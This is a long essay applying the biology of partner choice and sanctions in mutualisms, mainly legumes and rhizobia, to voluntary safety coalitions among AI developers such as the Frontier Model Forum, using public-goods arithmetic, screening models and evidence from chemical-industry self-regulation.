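# Partner choice and sanctions in mutualisms, applied to AI developer safety coalitions

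## Why unrelated partners cheat, in root nodules and among AI developers

Partner choice and sanctions are two ways unrelated species keep cooperating even though each could gain by cheating. Biologists developed these ideas to explain mutualisms, interactions between species from which both gain on average. Examples include clover and the bacteria in its roots, and reef fish and the smaller fish that eat their parasites. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have also begun to cooperate on safety while competing for customers and technical leadership. Each can save time and money by leaving the safety work to the others, and the biology of mutualism offers some tested answers to a roughly similar problem.

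Shared genes help explain cooperation among relatives. A young jay that helps feed its siblings also helps copies of its own genes, because siblings share about half of them. W. D. Hamilton's rule states that a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where c is the helper's reproductive loss, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their relatedness. For siblings, r is one half, so helping spreads when the gain is more than twice the loss. A pea plant and a bacterium have no recent common ancestor, so their r is effectively zero and the condition fails however small the loss. A bacterium will therefore keep feeding a pea only if it or its own descendants benefit in some other way.

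Here, a "cheater" is a partner that takes the benefits of an exchange while contributing less than others do. Cheating in this sense does not require intent, which bacteria lack. A strain that cheats may leave more offspring because it does less of the work.

### The exchange between legumes and rhizobia

Air is mostly nitrogen gas, but plants cannot use the gas directly, so a shortage of nitrogen limits plant growth across the globe. Legumes, the plant family that includes peas, beans, clover and soybeans, get nitrogen from an unusual source, soil bacteria called rhizobia. Rhizobia turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, which plants can use. The legume is the host, the larger partner, and the rhizobia are its symbionts, the smaller partners that live inside it.

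Each new pea plant has to pick up rhizobia from the soil, because it inherits none from its parent. Its roots release flavonoids, and compatible rhizobia respond with signal molecules. According to *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, this signalling restricts the pea to a narrow set of bacteria, mainly a single species. The bacteria then enter the root, and the plant forms a nodule around them, a small organ where it feeds them carbon. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) counted an average of 183 nodules per pea plant in their experiment. The descendants of a single bacterium usually fill each nodule, but a plant usually hosts several strains across its nodules.

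*Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the bacteria in a pea nodule swell into large cells called bacteroids, which use a lot of energy to fix nitrogen. The plant sends them dicarboxylates, carbon compounds made from the products of photosynthesis, and they send back ammonia. This exchange continues until the plant has the nitrogen it needs. Then the nodule ages and breaks down, and the bacteroids die without leaving descendants. The bacteria that never became bacteroids presumably escape into the soil, where they can infect another root and carry on the strain. In soybeans, bacteroids can usually still reproduce.

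Both the plants and the bacteria benefit from this. Westhoek and colleagues gave some pea plants a normal strain and others a mutant that differed only in a gene essential for fixing nitrogen. After three weeks the plants weighed about the same, probably because a pea seed carries a large reserve of nitrogen. After five weeks the average dry shoot mass was 0.68 grams for plants with the normal strain and 0.32 grams for plants with the mutant. The bacteria benefit by multiplying to high densities inside a nodule, and Underwood and colleagues cite evidence that clover raises the population of rhizobia in the surrounding soil.

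A strain of rhizobia that fixes less nitrogen can put more into its own reproduction. The plant feeds several strains at once, so the others may keep it healthy. Such strains constantly arise by mutation. Westhoek and colleagues note that ineffective rhizobia are common in at least some situations, where they reduce farmers' yields.

### When working pays

A small formula shows where the temptation comes from. Suppose n strains share a plant in equal parts. A strain that fixes nitrogen pays a cost c in lost reproduction. Its nitrogen helps the plant to grow, the larger plant has more carbon to give, and this extra carbon is worth b to the strains taken together. If every strain gets an equal part of it, the one that did the work receives b/n. Working therefore pays only when

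b/n > c.

Take b = 10 and c = 3. The numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement.

| Strains sharing the plant (n) | What the working strain gets back (b/n) | Its net gain from working (b/n − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | −2 |

In every row, a strain's work produces 7 more than it uses, but the share of the benefit that returns to that strain varies. When four strains all work, each receives 10, uses 3 and keeps 7. If one stops, it uses nothing and still receives a quarter of what the other three produce. Its net gain rises from 7 to 7.5, while each of the others' falls from 7 to 4.5. The others have the same incentive to stop, and if all four do, they all get nothing. A strain gains by stopping whenever the number of strains, n, exceeds b/c, which is 3.3 here. Economists call this a public goods problem.

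If anything, the formula overstates how well cooperation does. It compares what a strain gets by working with what it would get by idling, but selection also depends on how a strain does relative to its neighbours. When only one of a plant's two strains works, each receives 5, but the working strain uses up 3 and is left with 2. The idle strain would have had 7 if it had worked too, but it still does better than its neighbour. If the two strains' descendants compete mainly with each other for the next root, idling can spread even when b/n is larger than c.

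The formula also assumes that the plant returns carbon equally to all the bacteria, regardless of which ones fixed the nitrogen. Real plants need not do this, and much of the biology of cheating is about departures from equal sharing.

### Partner choice, sanctions and partner fidelity feedback

Partner choice means accepting or rejecting a partner before the exchange begins. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* gives the example of reef fish recognising and avoiding a cleaner fish that bites healthy flesh along with the parasites.

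To sanction a partner is to cut what it receives, after the exchange has begun, because it contributed too little. Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and the plants drop flowers that contain too many eggs. Soybeans and peas cut supplies to nodules that fix too little nitrogen.

Partner fidelity feedback ties two partners' fortunes together, so a cheater automatically loses without being punished. For example, mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria, pass from parent to offspring inside the host, so a line of mitochondria that ruined its host would die out with it.

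All three can occur between two people who share a flat. Partner choice is calling an applicant's last landlord before handing over a key. A sanction is refusing to keep cooking for a flatmate who never washes up. Partner fidelity feedback occurs when a flatmate forgets to have the boiler serviced and ends up taking cold showers, without anyone deciding to punish her.

Some researchers define "partner choice" more broadly than others. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* separates partner choice from sanctions by whether the host discriminates before or after resources change hands. Westhoek and colleagues draw the same distinction and complain that others use "partner choice" for both. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* describes a widely used scheme that sorts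 every mechanism into either partner choice or partner fidelity feedback, and counts sanctions as partner choice. Later theorists added screening to partner choice. Screening means setting entry conditions that only good partners find worth meeting, so that partners sort themselves. The narrow meaning is more useful for institutions, because checking an applicant and punishing a member require different powers.

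Each mechanism changes a different part of the calculation. If a sanction takes an amount s from a strain that doesn't work, a strain does better by working when b/n + s > c. With the numbers above, s must exceed 2 when there are ten strains, but only 0.5 when there are four. Partner fidelity feedback increases the share of b that returns to the symbiont that produced it. When a single symbiont is bound to a single host, all of b returns to it. The modelling study *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* found that this one-to-one feedback could keep a mutualism stable without any other safeguard, at least under certain circumstances. Legumes cannot rely on it as much, because many strains share a plant and none of them passes to its seeds.

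Partner choice changes who is in the group but not the payoff from cheating. That is enough when a partner's behaviour is a fixed trait, as it more or less is for a bacterial strain over one season. A partner that can change its behaviour still has an incentive to cheat once it has joined.

### What a safety commitment costs an AI developer, and who gains

A safety commitment is a developer's promise to take steps that make its AI systems less dangerous, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or holding back the release if the tests go badly. Keeping the promise is expensive, in part because chips running safety research cannot also train a stronger model or serve customers. Delay may be a larger burden, since a developer that slows down can lose its commercial lead to a rival that does not.

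The benefits spread much more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, treats this as a market failure: many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to pay to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says the result could be a race to the bottom among competing developers. He quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called it a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting.

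The formula for nodules applies to AI developers with little change. Let n be the number of leading developers, c the cost of a safety measure to the developer that takes it, and b the benefit to developers as a group, mainly a lower chance of a disaster that would ruin all their businesses. A developer acting alone gets b/n back. With b = 10, c = 3 and three developers, each gets 3.3 back, slightly more than the cost, as with three strains. But if 10 is the benefit to everyone and half of it goes to people outside the industry, then b is 5, each developer gets only 1.7 back, and none has a selfish reason to act.

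A developer that pays for safety keeps some of the return. Felstead allows that there may be a profit motive for safe AI if customers demand it or developers fear costly regulation. These private returns lower c in the formula, and a measure that earns back its whole cost needs no coalition. The problem concerns the measures that do not, and their number must be found empirically because the formula does not give it.

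*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race economically and contains the same division by n. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain, yet each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The model's "takeoff period" begins when AI automates the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three racing laboratories get through it in 18 months. A common rule that set the same share of computing power for research at every laboratory would lengthen it to 69 months and, in the main scenario, lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent. Gan presents these figures as a scenario and takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are useful for comparing the two regimes.

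The model also includes a second force, the contest for commercial leadership, which corresponds to the idle strain outcompeting its neighbour. Gan estimates how much of the gap in catastrophe probability each force explains. The shares depend on which force one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent when it is 25 percent. For developers, b/n > c therefore leaves out roughly half of the problem. A developer that acts alone bears c and also loses commercial ground, d, so it benefits from acting only if b/n > c + d.

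A rule that binds every developer changes both sides of that comparison. If all slow down together, none loses ground, so d disappears. Each developer also gets its share of the benefit from everyone's effort, including its own, which adds up to n times b/n, or b. The condition becomes b > c, which holds with b = 5 and c = 3, although no developer would have acted alone. This is the argument for a safety coalition, a body or agreement through which rival AI developers make or enforce shared safety commitments. Gan similarly finds that restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

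The same arithmetic limits what a coalition can do. If 80 percent of the benefit went to outsiders, b would be 2, and even a coalition whose members all complied would have no self-interested reason to adopt a measure that costs each member 3. A coalition can stop developers from free riding on one another, but the harm they jointly impose on everyone else is a matter for governments or for conscience.

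The agreement also does not enforce itself. Once the others comply, each member is again better off if it quietly stops complying, like the fourth strain in the pea. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

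### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for work on the safety of the most capable AI models, is the longest-standing body of this kind with the leading developers as members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2023) gave it four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge about risks with governments and others, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum's *Our mission* page lists only the first three as mandates, in slightly different words, and puts the main emphasis on severe risks to public safety, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

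Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. Its operating revenue is modest, at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025 (*Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025). A separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, financed by the four founders and several philanthropic donors, pays for outside research. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. In March 2025 the member firms also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

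People have disagreed from the start about what sort of body the Forum is. On the day it was announced, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum states that it does not lobby. Its US tax category, 501(c)(6), is for business leagues and would permit lobbying, so its legal form does not settle the matter. Enforcement matters more for the comparison with mutualisms, and none of the Forum's three mandates is to enforce its members' safety commitments. It does have conditions of entry, including a record of safety work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has yet set out its enforcement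 powers.

### From root nodules to rival companies

Nobody seems to have published a direct application of partner choice and sanctions to coalitions of AI developers, so each premise of the comparison needs separate support. The nearest work is Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which uses partner choice and sanctions to examine whether humans and AI systems will go on benefiting each other as AI grows more capable. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) uses the same ideas for a similar purpose. In both papers, the partners are humans and AI systems. Felstead and Gan write about rival developers but don't draw on the biology.

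Mohseni's point about leverage does apply to AI developers. Partner choice and sanctions both require leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs, and mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other. A legume has leverage over its rhizobia because it controls their supply of carbon.

Bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum might be able to hold AI developers to their safety commitments in a comparable way, through membership rules, exclusion and mutual evaluation. The biology supports this only if somebody can tell developers that keep their commitments from those that have stopped, and if somebody controls a supply that developers cannot easily get elsewhere and is willing to cut it. A pea plant benefits from starving an idle nodule because it saves carbon. It is much harder to see who would save anything by cutting off a leading AI company, or what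 they would withhold.

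## Choosing partners before they join

A host that rejects a cheater before the partnership begins loses nothing to it. This makes partner choice attractive, but the host must judge a candidate without having seen it work.

One party to a deal may not know the other's characteristics, such as how well a job applicant can program, or their later actions, such as how hard the new employee works when nobody is looking. Economists call these hidden characteristics and hidden actions. Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues (2011), in *Let the Right One In*, applied this distinction to mutualisms and confined partner choice to hidden characteristics, which leaves hidden actions to other safeguards.

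A client of the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* visits the same cleaner repeatedly, so it can choose based on whether that cleaner has stuck to parasites or bitten healthy flesh. Westhoek and colleagues attribute the success of partner choice on reefs to this record of past service. A pea plant has no such record to judge when rhizobia enter its root, because they begin to fix nitrogen only after they have changed into bacteroids inside a developing nodule.

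### Testing whether peas can choose

Several studies had nevertheless reported that legumes favour good nitrogen fixers at entry, but most compared strains that differed in many traits at once. A strain that swims faster, clings better to roots or poisons its competitors will start more nodules whether or not the plant prefers it.

Westhoek and colleagues removed this ambiguity by having the normal strain compete with their non-fixing mutant, which lacked only a working copy of the gene *nifH*. They also gave the bacteria marker genes so that a stain would turn one strain's nodules blue and the other's magenta, and they swapped the colours in half of the pots to check that the markers had no effect.

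Each pot received about 10,000 bacteria, with fixing and non-fixing strains mixed at 1:10, 1:1 or 10:1. If peas cannot choose, the fixing strain's share of the nodules should match its share of the mixture, giving a graph with a slope of 1. After three weeks the slope was 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.02. Peas given ten non-fixing bacteria for every fixing one had nodules filled in about that proportion.

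The experiment used only one variety of pea and one broken gene, so plants might still select bacteria by some other gene that usually accompanies good fixation. Westhoek and colleagues think this unlikely to help for long. A mutation in any of several genes can stop a strain from fixing nitrogen, and the plant would need a new mutation to recognise each new kind of cheater. Bacteria reproduce far faster than peas, so new cheaters would evolve faster than plants could evolve to recognise them. Choice at entry also allows dishonest signals, since a bacterium that produces the right molecule gets in whether or not it later fixes nitrogen. A plant that responds to the nitrogen it receives avoids both problems, and peas do penalise nodules that fix no nitrogen.

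Peas turn away most soil bacteria. Their chemical signalling may keep out disease-causing microbes that use similar signals, and it may match the plant to strains that suit it. But rhizobia use separate genes for signalling and for fixing nitrogen, so the signals can identify the right kind of bacterium without showing whether a particular one will fix nitrogen.

A developer applying to join a safety coalition falls somewhere between the cleaner and the bacterium. Leading AI companies are few and well known, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so they have records that others can examine. But the most important promise concerns a situation that a company may not yet have faced, such as holding back a finished model while a rival releases its own, in which case it has no record on that choice for others to examine.

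### Entry costs that sort partners

Screening avoids the problem because the host doesn't have to recognise quality. Archetti and colleagues illustrate it with the bobtail squid, which houses luminous *Vibrio fischeri* bacteria in a light organ. The light may hide the squid's moonlit shadow from predators. Making light takes about 20 percent of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that stay dark grow faster in the laboratory. Yet biologists had found only luminous strains in the light organ. The squid cannot pick out these strains beforehand, because the bacteria do not glow until they are inside.

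The squid's light organ contains enzymes that can make toxic forms of oxygen. Luminous bacteria protect themselves because the reaction that produces their light uses up the oxygen these enzymes need. Dark bacteria lack this protection, and mutants that could not glow normally were three to four times worse at colonising the squid. The test works because the reaction that protects the bacteria also makes the light the squid needs.

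Archetti and colleagues express the idea in a short model. The host offers a reward w and demands an effort e. A good partner puts a value v_Q on each unit of reward and a bad partner puts a lower value v_q on it. Either type gains its value of the reward minus the effort, so only good partners have a reason to enter when

v_q·w < e < v_Q·w.

Suppose the reward is 10 units, each worth 0.8 to a good partner and 0.3 to a bad one. The whole reward is then worth 8 to the good partner and 3 to the bad one, so only the good partner would join at an entry cost of 5. Both would join at a cost of 2, and neither would at a cost of 9.

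The outside option, what a partner would get by staying away, shifts this range. If both types could earn 2 on their own, the good partner would accept a cost of at most 6, and any cost above 1 would deter the bad one. A host that wants more effort from partners with good alternatives has to offer them more.

Good and bad partners may also value the reward equally but differ in how hard they find the task. The squid's poison, for example, is deadly to dark bacteria but manageable for luminous ones. This version is easier to apply to companies, because we can test any entry rule by asking whether a careless developer would find it harder to meet than a careful one would.

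Strict terms can fail to separate good partners from bad ones when other hosts offer lax terms. Suppose a good partner values each unit of reward at 2 and a bad partner values it at 1. Some hosts offer 5 units for an effort of 10, while others offer 2 units for an effort of 2. The bad partner would lose 5 on the strict terms and breaks even on the lax ones. But the good partner also prefers the lax terms, because it gains 2 on them and nothing on the strict ones. Good partners therefore evolve to do less. Economists call this adverse selection. A strict host could win them back by offering 4 units for an effort of 6. The good partner would again gain 2, and the bad partner would still lose 2. The host would get less work than it first demanded because it can't tell the two types apart.

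Screening does not prevent all cheating. Glowing bacteria remove oxygen from the light organ, which benefits every bacterium there, so a dark one that gets in can benefit without glowing. Archetti and colleagues knew of no evidence that the squid singles out such bacteria for punishment. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, report that the squid does eliminate dark *V. fischeri* after entry, by mechanisms that biologists do not fully understand. If so, even the standard example of screening relies partly on a later penalty.

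Mistakes in screening can also maintain variation in partner quality. If hosts always chose well, poor partners should eventually disappear, yet partners in nature still vary. Archetti (2019), in *Maintenance of variation in mutualism by screening*, modelled hosts that sometimes assign costs and rewards to the wrong type and found that good and bad partners could then coexist indefinitely. A coalition with imperfect entry rules should expect some poor members.

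### Competing to be chosen

Where hosts can choose, candidates have a reason to make themselves attractive. Hammerstein and Noë call such situations biological markets. Client fish that travel widely enough to visit several cleaners get better service than those that can reach only one, because they can leave a cleaner that bites them and go to another. Researchers produced a similar effect in wild vervet monkeys by giving one low-ranking female the means to supply food to her group. The others groomed her more in return, but this advantage shrank once a second female could supply food too.

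More generous hosts may also attract better partners. Archetti and colleagues describe four species of acacia tree that house ants. In the two species that offer plenty of food and housing, ants that defend the tree occupy at least 95 percent of the trees. In the two that offer much less, ants that give no protection occupy between 40 and 60 percent. The difference arises partly because the part of a well-provisioned tree with defending ants grows faster, and their colony becomes large enough to kill its competitors.

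All these choosers respond to something real, such as a bite or a supply of food. A coalition that admits developers based on their commitments responds to promises, and competition may affect promises differently from conduct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, tested this with 246 participants at a Chinese university. In each round, a sender had 10 yuan and could pass some of it to a responder. The experimenters tripled the amount passed, and the responder could return part of it. Every sender faced two responders, who first declared how much they would return.

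In some rounds the sender chose between the two responders after seeing their declarations, and in others a computer picked one at random. The declaration was binding for some groups, while in the rest the selected responder could return a different amount. The table gives the averages in yuan.

| How the responder was selected | Declaration | Sent | Promised | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Not binding | 3.11 | 3.80 | 2.45 |
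| By the sender | Not binding | 4.57 | 8.76 | 5.44 |
| At random | Binding | 3.75 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| By the sender | Binding | 6.21 | 10.13 | 10.13 |

When responders' promises were not binding, competition improved their conduct, more than doubling the amount they returned. But it raised promises by more, so the average shortfall grew from 1.35 to 3.32 yuan. The proportion returned changed little, from 64 percent of the promised amount without competition to 62 percent with it. The trend over the five rounds is more worrying, because under competition without enforcement, responders promised a growing share of the money while the amounts they returned fell.

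The larger the gap between promise and return in one round, the less senders sent in the next. Once the researchers accounted for the actual return, the earlier promise no longer predicted what senders did. Binding promises closed the gap by design, but without competition they did not significantly increase the amounts sent, probably because responders had little reason to promise much when they faced no competition.

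Participants played for a few yuan in a laboratory, so the numbers do not carry over to AI companies. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which competition raised non-binding offers without raising actual transfers. Companies that compete to look responsible may therefore improve their commitments faster than their conduct.

A safety coalition also has less choice of partners than a travelling fish, which can swim to another reef if a cleaner bites it. If one of the few leading developers refuses to join, recruiting a different developer won't slow down the first one's models. The coalition may want the least careful developer most, because restraint by that developer would do the most good. Hosts in biology rarely face this problem, since a plant loses nothing when a useless bacterium stays in the soil.

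### The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page groups its admission criteria under capability, a record of safety, and an intention to contribute. These criteria contain five requirements, some of which would be much harder for a careless developer to meet than others.

Applicants to the Frontier Model Forum must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer less than a year behind the leaders can qualify. This requirement is very expensive to meet and hard to fake, since anyone with access to a model can test it. But it is evidence of skill and money, and a careless developer can meet it as easily as a careful one, perhaps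 sooner if it spends less on safety. The requirement works roughly like the pea's chemical signalling, which finds the right kind of partner.

An applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Any firm with competent staff can write such guidelines. Publishing them exposes the firm to embarrassment if it later ignores them, but only if somebody notices. When a firm joins, its guidelines are much like the responders' declarations in the trust game.

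The requirement for safety reviews comes closer to the conduct that matters. Applicants must provide evidence that they assess models throughout their life cycle and that these assessments "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment." Because the rule says only "may", an applicant whose reviews have never delayed a release could satisfy it. A history of delayed releases would be more convincing, because each delay loses sales that a developer concerned only with appearances would be reluctant to give up. Even this evidence would need interpretation, since companies also delay products for commercial reasons and can present those delays as caution.

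Support for outside research could be the most useful of the five. The Forum requires evidence that applicants support safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society. If this meant giving outsiders real access to a model and letting them publish what they found, it would work like the squid's poison, posing little risk to a developer with well-tested models but a great risk to one with something to hide. A research grant would not separate applicants in this way, because it costs every donor the same. The published wording does not specify how much access or independence an evaluator must have, so an applicant might satisfy it with either real access or a grant.

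Members must also commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. The Forum's revenue of $3 million in fiscal 2025 averages $500,000 for each of six members. That amount may discourage a small company with a passing interest, but it is very little for a firm that spends billions of dollars on computing. Careless firms also pay no more than careful ones, so in the screening model such a fee separates the two only if careful developers value membership more.

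The Forum could not demand much more of its members unless membership offered them more. Members help shape best practices, receive shared information about threats and get some credit for taking part. These are real benefits, but a developer can train and sell a frontier model without them. An entry rule that was hard to meet would probably lead some companies to stay out, including careful ones.

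The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might change this. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan reports that its founders are modelling it on FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerages. Most of these brokerages must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so it can demand a great deal of them. AI developers have no comparable need to join a standards body. Unless customers or insurers start to insist on membership, the authority will lack the feature that makes firms put up with FINRA's rules.

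### Who has joined, and who has stayed out

The Frontier Model Forum lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them founded it. The news section of its *Publications* page, which runs into 2026, records only one later round of admissions, when Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has thus had little opportunity to screen companies with its entry rules. The list does not include xAI, the French developer Mistral, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies may never have applied, so their absence is weak evidence about their safety work.

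Signatures to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also show which developers accept which terms. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies to the most capable models. When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

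The last column of the table shows who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | EU code of practice, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Whole code | Signed |
| Google | Member | Whole code | Signed |
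| OpenAI | Member | Whole code | Signed |
| Microsoft | Member | Whole code | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Member | Whole code | Did not sign |
| Meta | Member | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Not a member | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Mistral | Not a member | Whole code | Did not sign |

If these bodies sorted developers by their care for safety, each company should tend to fall on the same side every time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do, but the others do not fit a single ranking. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused the EU code. xAI accepted the code's safety chapter but declined the parts on copyright and transparency. Mistral signed the whole code but does not belong to the Forum.

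Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. A company could refuse to sign for these reasons however carefully it tests its models, and signing doesn't guarantee careful testing. The decision depends at least partly on a company's legal exposure and its relations with the government concerned, which would make signing a less reliable indicator of safety.

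The EU code has a stronger incentive behind it than any other body in the table. According to the news report *Meta eu ai act code of practice agreement*, the EU promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, while companies that refuse may face closer scrutiny. The AI Act binds both groups, and the EU can fine companies that break it. In the model's terms, the EU, unlike an industry body, can offer developers a reward they cannot get elsewhere, and can do so whether or not their rivals approve.

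The growing number of agreements creates the other problem from the screening model, the lax alternative. A developer that wants credit for responsibility can choose an agreement that demands little. Meta's record is consistent with this. Stan cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and then drafted the White House accord, which has no penalties. The record is also consistent with a sincere preference for American rules over European ones, and one company's choices cannot settle the question.

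In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed another agreement, a call for AI safety led by the French president that includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. If outsiders give as much credit for signing a weak agreement as a strong one, careful developers have little reason to accept the strong one.

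### When the wrong firms join

The chemical industry has a longer record of the kinds of firms that join voluntary programmes. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with nearby communities. For years the programme had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

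Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories had to file with the government. Because firms outside the programme also had to report, they could compare members with non-members. They found that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. The programme also did not appear to improve its members, whose emissions fell more slowly than those of non-members.

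The screening inequality helps explain how this can happen. It assumes that good partners value the reward more than bad ones do, but a company with a poor reputation may have more to gain from a badge of responsibility. If a heavy polluter values membership at 8 and a clean firm values it at 3, the polluter will pay an entry fee of 5 and the clean firm won't. No flat fee would bring in the clean firm and keep the polluter out. The programme would need a requirement that costs polluters more, such as cutting emissions to a set level.

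Lenox and Jennifer Nash followed this up in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), which compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes. Their results suggest that programmes without a credible threat to expel non-compliant firms tend to attract heavier polluters, and that a programme that does expel members can avoid this. The threat can improve the pool of applicants before anyone has been expelled, because a firm that does not intend to comply expects to lose its badge and get bad publicity. Four programmes in different industries are a small basis for a general rule, and they differed in more than their penalties.

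These findings don't transfer directly to the Frontier Model Forum. Its members include companies that published safety research before the Forum existed, and six members are too few to test statistically whether it attracts more or less careful developers. King and Lenox could also compare pollution at members and non-members, whereas no equivalent public record covers the risks that AI developers take. The chemical industry evidence does show that membership of a voluntary programme isn't by itself evidence of better conduct. Whether the Forum can expel a member affects who joins as well as how members behave.

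### The case for a public baseline

Defenders of entry rules can argue that a rule is useful even if it fails to separate careful developers from careless ones, because it may make all of them write down what they intend to do. Journalists, employees and governments can then compare a company's conduct with its stated intentions. Until a developer publishes its guidelines, outsiders may not know what would count as breaking them.

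The Frontier Model Forum has added detail to this baseline. It has published briefs on the components of a safety framework and on thresholds (the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must act), and technical reports on testing dangerous capabilities and on third-party assessments. A newcomer can use them to see what established developers regard as normal practice, and a regulator can borrow from them, whether or not the Forum chose its members well.

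The trust game lends the argument some support. Responders who competed by making non-binding promises broke many of them but still returned more than twice as much as responders who did not have to compete. An optimist could expect competition over published commitments to improve developers' conduct in a similar way, even if that conduct falls short of what they promised.

But in the game, senders saw how much money came back after every round, and they cut their next investment when it fell short. The public has no such figure for an AI developer. People can read a company's promise to suspend a dangerous model, but they may not know what its internal tests found or whether managers overruled the results. A weak baseline may also discourage companies from doing more if they earn full credit for meeting it, since further effort would cost money and bring no additional recognition.

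## How legumes penalise bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen

Peas cannot distinguish nitrogen-fixing rhizobia from cheaters when the bacteria enter the root, so any mechanism that keeps rhizobia fixing nitrogen has to act later, inside the nodule. A coalition that admits developers based on their promises similarly depends on later penalties. Legumes provide some of the best evidence on how such penalties work because researchers can stop one nodule from fixing nitrogen, leave its neighbour alone and count the bacteria in each.

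### Why helping the plant is not enough

Stuart West, Toby Kiers and colleagues set out the theory in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (2002). They modelled two ways in which fixing nitrogen might benefit a strain even without penalties from the plant, and found both too weak to explain why bacteria do it.

One possible reason rhizobia fix nitrogen is that doing so helps their relatives in the soil. A well-fed plant leaks more carbon compounds from its roots, and these feed nearby rhizobia, some of which belong to the same strain as the bacteria in the nodule. By Hamilton's rule, this could favour fixing if the neighbours were closely enough related. But the leaked carbon feeds every strain around the root, including those that fix no nitrogen. Neighbouring relatives also compete with each other for new roots, which cancels part of the gain from feeding them.

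The other way a strain can benefit from fixing nitrogen is by helping the plant grow, but if n strains share the resulting benefit b equally, the strain that fixed the nitrogen gets only b/n. Bacteria in the same nodule are usually clones, so helping each other would evolve easily, but the nitrogen goes to the whole plant.

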